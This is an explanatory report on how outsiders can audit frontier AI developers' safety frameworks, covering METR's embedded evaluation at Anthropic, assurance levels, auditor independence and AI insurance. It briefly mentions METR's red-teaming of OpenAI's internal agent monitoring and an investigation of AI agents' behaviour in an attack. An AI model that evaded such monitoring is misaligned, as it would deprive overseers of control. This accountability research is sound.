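*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by researchers at the non-profit SaferAI, scores twelve developers' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It gives a reason for each of the 780 scores, so a developer can dispute any of them. Anthropic came first with 34%, Cohere came last with 8%, and the median was 18%. Seven of the twelve scored zero for internal audit, and none reached 25% for defining how much risk it would accept.

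The researchers scored only what developers had documented, and they warn that developers may not follow their documented commitments in practice. They recorded whether each commitment was present but did not judge its quality. A developer that publishes a detailed framework and ignores it could therefore outscore a careful developer that documents little.

A published document can also leave out the detail that matters most. In August 2026, for example, Anthropic told the public that AI had not yet doubled the pace of its research. A doubling would have met a threshold in the RSP. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company was less sure in the private version. Anthropic put its central estimate of the speedup just below two and thought this more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". The public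 statement fairly summarized the central estimate, but an investor would have wanted to know that Anthropic thought it might already have passed the threshold.

### How a compliance review works

Homewood and colleagues describe how an outside reviewer could check whether a developer follows its own safety framework. By May 2025, Anthropic and G42, a developer in the United Arab Emirates, had committed to commissioning such reviews.

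A developer that wants an outside review of a framework promising weapons tests before every release first chooses a reviewer. A large accounting firm knows how to check records, while an evaluation organisation such as METR can tell a strong test from a weak one, so Homewood and colleagues suggest hiring one of each for a more ambitious review.

The reviewer then collects evidence. Organisation charts show who should approve a release, and internal reports show how the developer meant to run the tests. Staff can explain in interviews what they did, and the code and logs show what the tests contained. The code and logs are the most useful evidence, but the developer may hesitate to share them because leaking them would do the most damage.

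Next, the reviewer turns the policy into a list of things it can check. For the promise about weapons tests, it might look for a dated test report on each model, the responsible officer's signature, and a release date later than both. The RSP's "strong argument" that risk is low is much harder to check this way. A reviewer can confirm that Anthropic wrote an argument, but judging its strength takes an expert on the risk.

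Finally, the developer decides what to publish and what to do about any failures. In the cheapest version that Homewood and colleagues describe, an accounting firm looks at policies and organisation charts, and the developer announces only that a review took place, so a buyer would not learn the result. In the most thorough version, the developer publishes a summary, shares detailed results privately with key stakeholders, and delays some releases or training until it complies in the most important areas. A large customer or investor could ask to be one of those stakeholders.

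Reviewers usually check a sample, so their chance of finding a violation depends on how many cases they open. If a developer made 40 releases and skipped the tests for two of them, a reviewer who checks ten at random finds at least one violation with probability

$$1 - \frac{30 \times 29}{40 \times 39} \approx 0.44$$

If the reviewer checks only five, the probability is about 24%. In the earlier worked example, a supplier interested only in money kept its promise once the chance of being caught passed 30%, so a sample of ten would be enough but a sample of five would not. The reviewer's freedom to publish matters as much as its access, because customers can punish a violation only if they hear about it. If a finding has an even chance of becoming public, the 44% for a sample of ten falls to 22%, and the supplier does better by breaking its promise.

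Reviews may also improve compliance directly. Homewood and colleagues cite research finding that employees perform better when they expect an audit, and that they may tell an auditor about problems they have kept from senior managers.

The main danger of outside audits is a leak. Homewood and colleagues cite a count of 247 security incidents at public companies between 2000 and 2020 that came through third parties. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers stole a key for using public AI models, and that in May they tried and failed to reach internal data through a connection METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes that no sensitive information leaked and has since spent more on security.

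### Four levels of assurance

An audit can be two weeks of testing or years of inspection. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show readers how much they can rely on an audit. They call their cost estimates very uncertain.

| Level | Time and rough cost | What a buyer could conclude | What the auditor could miss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Standard tests of one system found no glaring problem | Abilities that take skill to draw out; staff who ignore the written policy; anything the developer hides |
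| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | The auditor repeated some of the developer's tests and confirmed that staff followed the release rules | Problems outside the sample; secret training runs; skilled fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | The developer did no major training out of the auditor's sight | Tampering with the monitoring system; collusion between several parties |
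| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | The developer kept to agreed limits, even if it was trying to cheat | Methods of evasion that nobody has yet thought of |

At AAL-1, the auditor accepts most of what the developer says without checking it. At AAL-2, the auditor also reads internal safety documents, samples training logs, interviews staff in several departments, and checks that the model it tested is the one customers use. An AAL-3 auditor can examine anything in the company and is paid by someone other than the developer. Brundage and colleagues think AAL-4 might one day be used to verify an agreement between the United States and China. They recommended AAL-1 for all leading models and AAL-2 soon for the most advanced developers, but thought that AAL-3 was very difficult at the time and AAL-4 was infeasible.

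A buyer can misread even a correct audit. A developer runs many models at once, including research versions, previews for partners and copies adapted for particular customers, and an auditor who approves the main product has not examined the others. The developer might also relax a filter a week after the auditor leaves. Brundage and colleagues want audit conclusions to expire automatically when something they depend on changes. Until audits work that way, a buyer needs to ask which models the auditor examined and when, much as it would ask what a SOC 2 report covers.

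The largest developers can afford outside audits. Anthropic could pay for a basic AAL-2 audit with a few minutes' revenue. Secrecy and the shortage of qualified auditors are harder to overcome than the cost.

### Reviews of Anthropic and OpenAI

METR worked mostly from documents when it reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists what Anthropic showed it, including five passages missing from the public version, a draft internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. In a review dated 8 May, METR (2026) concluded that the section did not adequately support its conclusion. It thought a survey Anthropic relied on had problems with its sample size and framing and provided little evidence about the overall risk. METR's decision to publish these criticisms suggests that it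 was not trying to please Anthropic.

METR also ran a pilot with several developers early in the year. The companies had no right to approve the report, but each could redact or anonymise its own non-public information, or withdraw without outsiders knowing. Developers with embarrassing results had the most reason to withdraw, so those that stayed might have looked better than the industry as a whole. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* acknowledges that the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability".

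In September, Dario Amodei promised to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic with access like an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had started. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave the six company equipment, workspace and internal tools, and that it can require METR to redact certain sensitive findings. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) stresses that Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions. Anthropic can therefore keep some evidence out of a report but cannot stop METR from giving its verdict.

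In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR shared its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its own findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought the company might already have crossed the threshold.

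Anthropic has a good reason for the redactions, since a detailed account of how it speeds up research would help competitors. But METR said much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. An investor therefore has to trust METR's judgement as well as its honesty, and cannot get a second opinion from the published report.

METR's publications also include *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, a report on a similar test at Anthropic, and a brief investigation of how AI agents behaved in the Hugging Face attack. Customers could not test a developer's internal monitoring themselves because they have no access to it.

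The companies do not pay METR for any of this work. METR is funded mainly by donations and earns a little from a contract with the European AI Office. It refuses funding from AI companies and gifts from employees of leading developers, but it does use significant free access to the companies' models. In August, METR reported that donors had committed about $71 million over six months, so it could keep operating if it lost any one company's goodwill.

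According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Faculty, the AI unit of the consulting firm Accenture, will test models and safeguards from inside Anthropic. The two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up this kind of work. Anthropic admits that the industry has no standards yet for what such evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way of paying for them.

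| | METR's pilot, early 2026 | METR inside Anthropic | Accenture inside Anthropic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Access | Non-public information that companies chose to share | Internal tools, equipment and workspace for six people | Comparable to an employee's |
| Money | Donations to METR | Donations to METR | At least $1 billion expected from each company |
| Redactions | Companies could redact or anonymise | Anthropic can redact non-public information | No industry standard |
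| Publication | No company approval, but silent withdrawal allowed | No veto over conclusions | No industry standard |

Anthropic says that evaluators should hold no shares in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture, with revenue of about $70 billion a year, does not need Anthropic to survive. But in December, Anthropic (2025) announced a joint business group with Accenture and plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff on Claude. Accenture sells services built on the product it now evaluates, so a damning report on Claude would hurt its sales. Buyers should give more weight to METR's findings until Accenture has published findings unfavorable to Anthropic.

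Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties might have to decline an audit, that METR has too few people, and that Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time. Embedded evaluators also lack the legal authority of the bank supervisors to whom Amodei had compared them.

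METR's published criticisms partly address the complaint about friendships, but not the point about access. Anthropic granted that access voluntarily and could end it as soon as METR found something serious. Buyers would at least see an abrupt end to the arrangement and could draw their own conclusions.

### Who pays the auditor

The best evidence that payment affects what auditors report comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. Its regulator required heavily polluting plants to get an outside audit every year, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the regulator to test an alternative and published the results in 2013 as *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

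Researchers randomly assigned about half of 473 plants to new audit rules for two years. Under those rules, auditors were randomly assigned to plants and received a fixed fee from a central fund. Engineers returned to some plants to repeat the auditors' measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate. The remaining plants kept hiring their own auditors.

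Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particles in their smoke, but the researchers' teams took the same measurements and found that 59% did. Auditors had recorded many readings just below the limit. Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to pass a plant that exceeded the limit. The plants responded by cutting pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, and most of the reduction came from the worst offenders. Some auditing firms worked under both systems and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the difference did not come from hiring more honest people.

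The trial changed how auditors were chosen, where their fees came from and how their work was checked, all at the same time, so it cannot show which change mattered most. Still, it suggests that when a developer chooses and pays its own reviewer, this should worry buyers more than the reviewer's reputation reassures them.

Pollution audits are only a partial guide to AI audits. An engineer can put a probe in a chimney and compare the reading with a legal limit, but there is no agreed way to measure how much a model helps someone make a weapon, so two honest evaluators may disagree. Gujarat's regulator could also punish the plants it caught. It had hundreds of plants and many auditors to match at random, whereas there are perhaps a dozen leading AI developers and few organisations able to evaluate them.

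Pressure on auditors can come from their need for access as well as from fees. The auditors in Gujarat wanted to be hired again. METR takes no fee, but it needs access to do its work, so a developer that can withdraw access has some of the power of a paying client. A law or contract that guaranteed access for a fixed period would do more to reduce that power than a central fund, which would not fix the access problem.

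Repeat measurement is probably the easiest part to copy. The government institutes in Washington and London already test leading models. They could rerun a random sample of a private evaluator's reported tests, but would need the same model version and test conditions. An evaluator that expected these checks would have less reason to skew its results.

### Whether buyers require a review

No customer or investor is publicly known to have required an independent review of a safety framework as a condition of paying. The closest evidence is a third-hand figure that 8% of corporate requests for AI bids require a red-team report, and a test of one product may be enough to meet that requirement. 张 found no public evidence that safety spending had yet given a developer a competitive advantage that let it charge more or lock in renewals. The push for embedded evaluators came from Amodei and from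 the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

Cost partly explains this. The large companies in a16z's survey each spent about $7 million a year on language models, so commissioning an AAL-2 audit at $1 million would add 14% to a company's bill. A hundred such companies could split the audit for $10,000 each, but any of them could refuse to pay and still read the published result. A developer can avoid this problem by paying for the audit and recovering the cost through its prices, but that creates the same conflict of interest that corrupted the audits in Gujarat.

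Governments have more power to break the deadlock because they buy on behalf of many agencies at once. Brundage and colleagues recommend writing audit requirements into public purchasing, with stricter ones for health and defence. They also expect audits to reduce adverse selection, since a careful developer could prove that it deserved the business. For that to happen, purchasing officers need to receive the audit in a form they can use. 张 suggests asking which risks the evaluators covered, whether the developer fixed the problems they found, and whether customers get enough information to judge if a system suits them.

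### What insurers can price

A customer who never reads an audit might still respond to it through the price of insurance. An insurer sets a yearly premium *P* roughly as

$$P = \frac{pL + m}{1 - e}$$

Here *p* is the chance of a claim during the year and *L* is the average payment. The margin *m* covers the insurer's uncertainty about both, and *e* is the share of the premium that goes to expenses and profit. If a bank's chatbot has a 2% chance of causing a $5 million loss, the expected loss is $100,000. With a margin of $50,000 and a quarter of the premium going to expenses and profit, the bank pays $200,000. If the insurer halves both its estimate of the chance and the margin because of an audit of the underlying model, the premium falls to $100,000.

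That saving would not pay for even an AAL-1 audit. But if a thousand of the developer's customers each saved that much, they would save $100 million a year in total, and the developer could charge more for an audited model. Brundage and colleagues hope for this effect among businesses that build on leading models, and for cheaper insurance for the developers.

Insurers have few past claims from which to estimate *p* and *L*, and some have responded by excluding AI from their cover. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, issued optional clauses, effective January 2026, that exclude harm caused by generative AI from general business liability cover. In 2025, AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley asked American regulators for permission to use their own exclusions, although AIG said it had no immediate plans to use them. A company with an ordinary liability policy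 may therefore have no cover for harm caused by its chatbot. Brundage and colleagues want governments to decide quickly on requests for exclusions, and to require leading developers that sell to the state to carry explicit AI cover.

Other insurers sell policies designed for AI. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. In 2025 the Canadian company Armilla began offering a policy, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, that pays when a model performs worse than it did in Armilla's initial assessment. The policy might pay if a chatbot's accuracy fell from 95% to 85% and a customer sued, but it would not pay if the accuracy had been 85% all along.

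The American start-up AI Underwriting Company, which also launched in 2025, publishes a standard for AI agents called AIUC-1, has companies tested against it, and has advertised up to $50 million of insurance cover for those that pass. The standard mostly addresses problems such as data leaks, unreliable answers and attacks on the agent, which customers already have a reason to pay to prevent. Two of Brundage's co-authors work for the company, which stands to gain if buyers start to demand audits.

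Catastrophe is far harder to insure because the losses would arrive together. An insurer with many unrelated policies can predict its average claim closely, but thousands of businesses may depend on one model with one fault. If the claim on each of *n* policies varies by *σ*, and *ρ* measures how far claims move together, the average claim varies by

$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{1 + (n-1)\rho}{n}}$$

If an insurer sells 10,000 policies with unrelated losses, the average loss per policy has a standard deviation of only 1% of *σ*, the standard deviation of the loss on a single policy. If the correlation between losses, *ρ*, is just 0.1, that rises to 32% of *σ*, and selling more policies barely reduces it.

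The possible losses are also too large for insurers to cover. The world's reinsurers, which insure other insurers, held somewhat more than $700 billion of capital in 2025, which must also cover hurricanes and earthquakes. OpenAI's definition of severe harm starts at hundreds of billions of dollars. The company's own cover for new kinds of AI risk was reportedly no more than $300 million in October 2025. Anthropic had good reason to tell its shareholders that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover an AI catastrophe.

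Limits on insurance cover also weaken a developer's incentive to prevent a disaster. Suppose a developer has $1 billion of cover, and a safeguard would cut the yearly chance of a $100 billion disaster by a tenth of a percentage point. The safeguard would save the public $100 million a year on average, but the insurer only $1 million. The insurer would therefore reduce the premium by about $1 million, and a developer that looked only at its premium would reject the safeguard if it cost $2 million a year.

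American law deals with a similar gap in nuclear power by dividing the loss. The operator of a reactor site buys $500 million of private insurance. After an accident, all operators together must contribute up to about $16 billion, and the law caps their liability beyond that. Nuclear insurers inspect the plants they cover because they would pay first. An AI insurer with $500 million at stake could likewise justify spending $1 million on an AAL-2 audit if the audit cut the yearly chance of a full claim by more than 0.2 percentage points.
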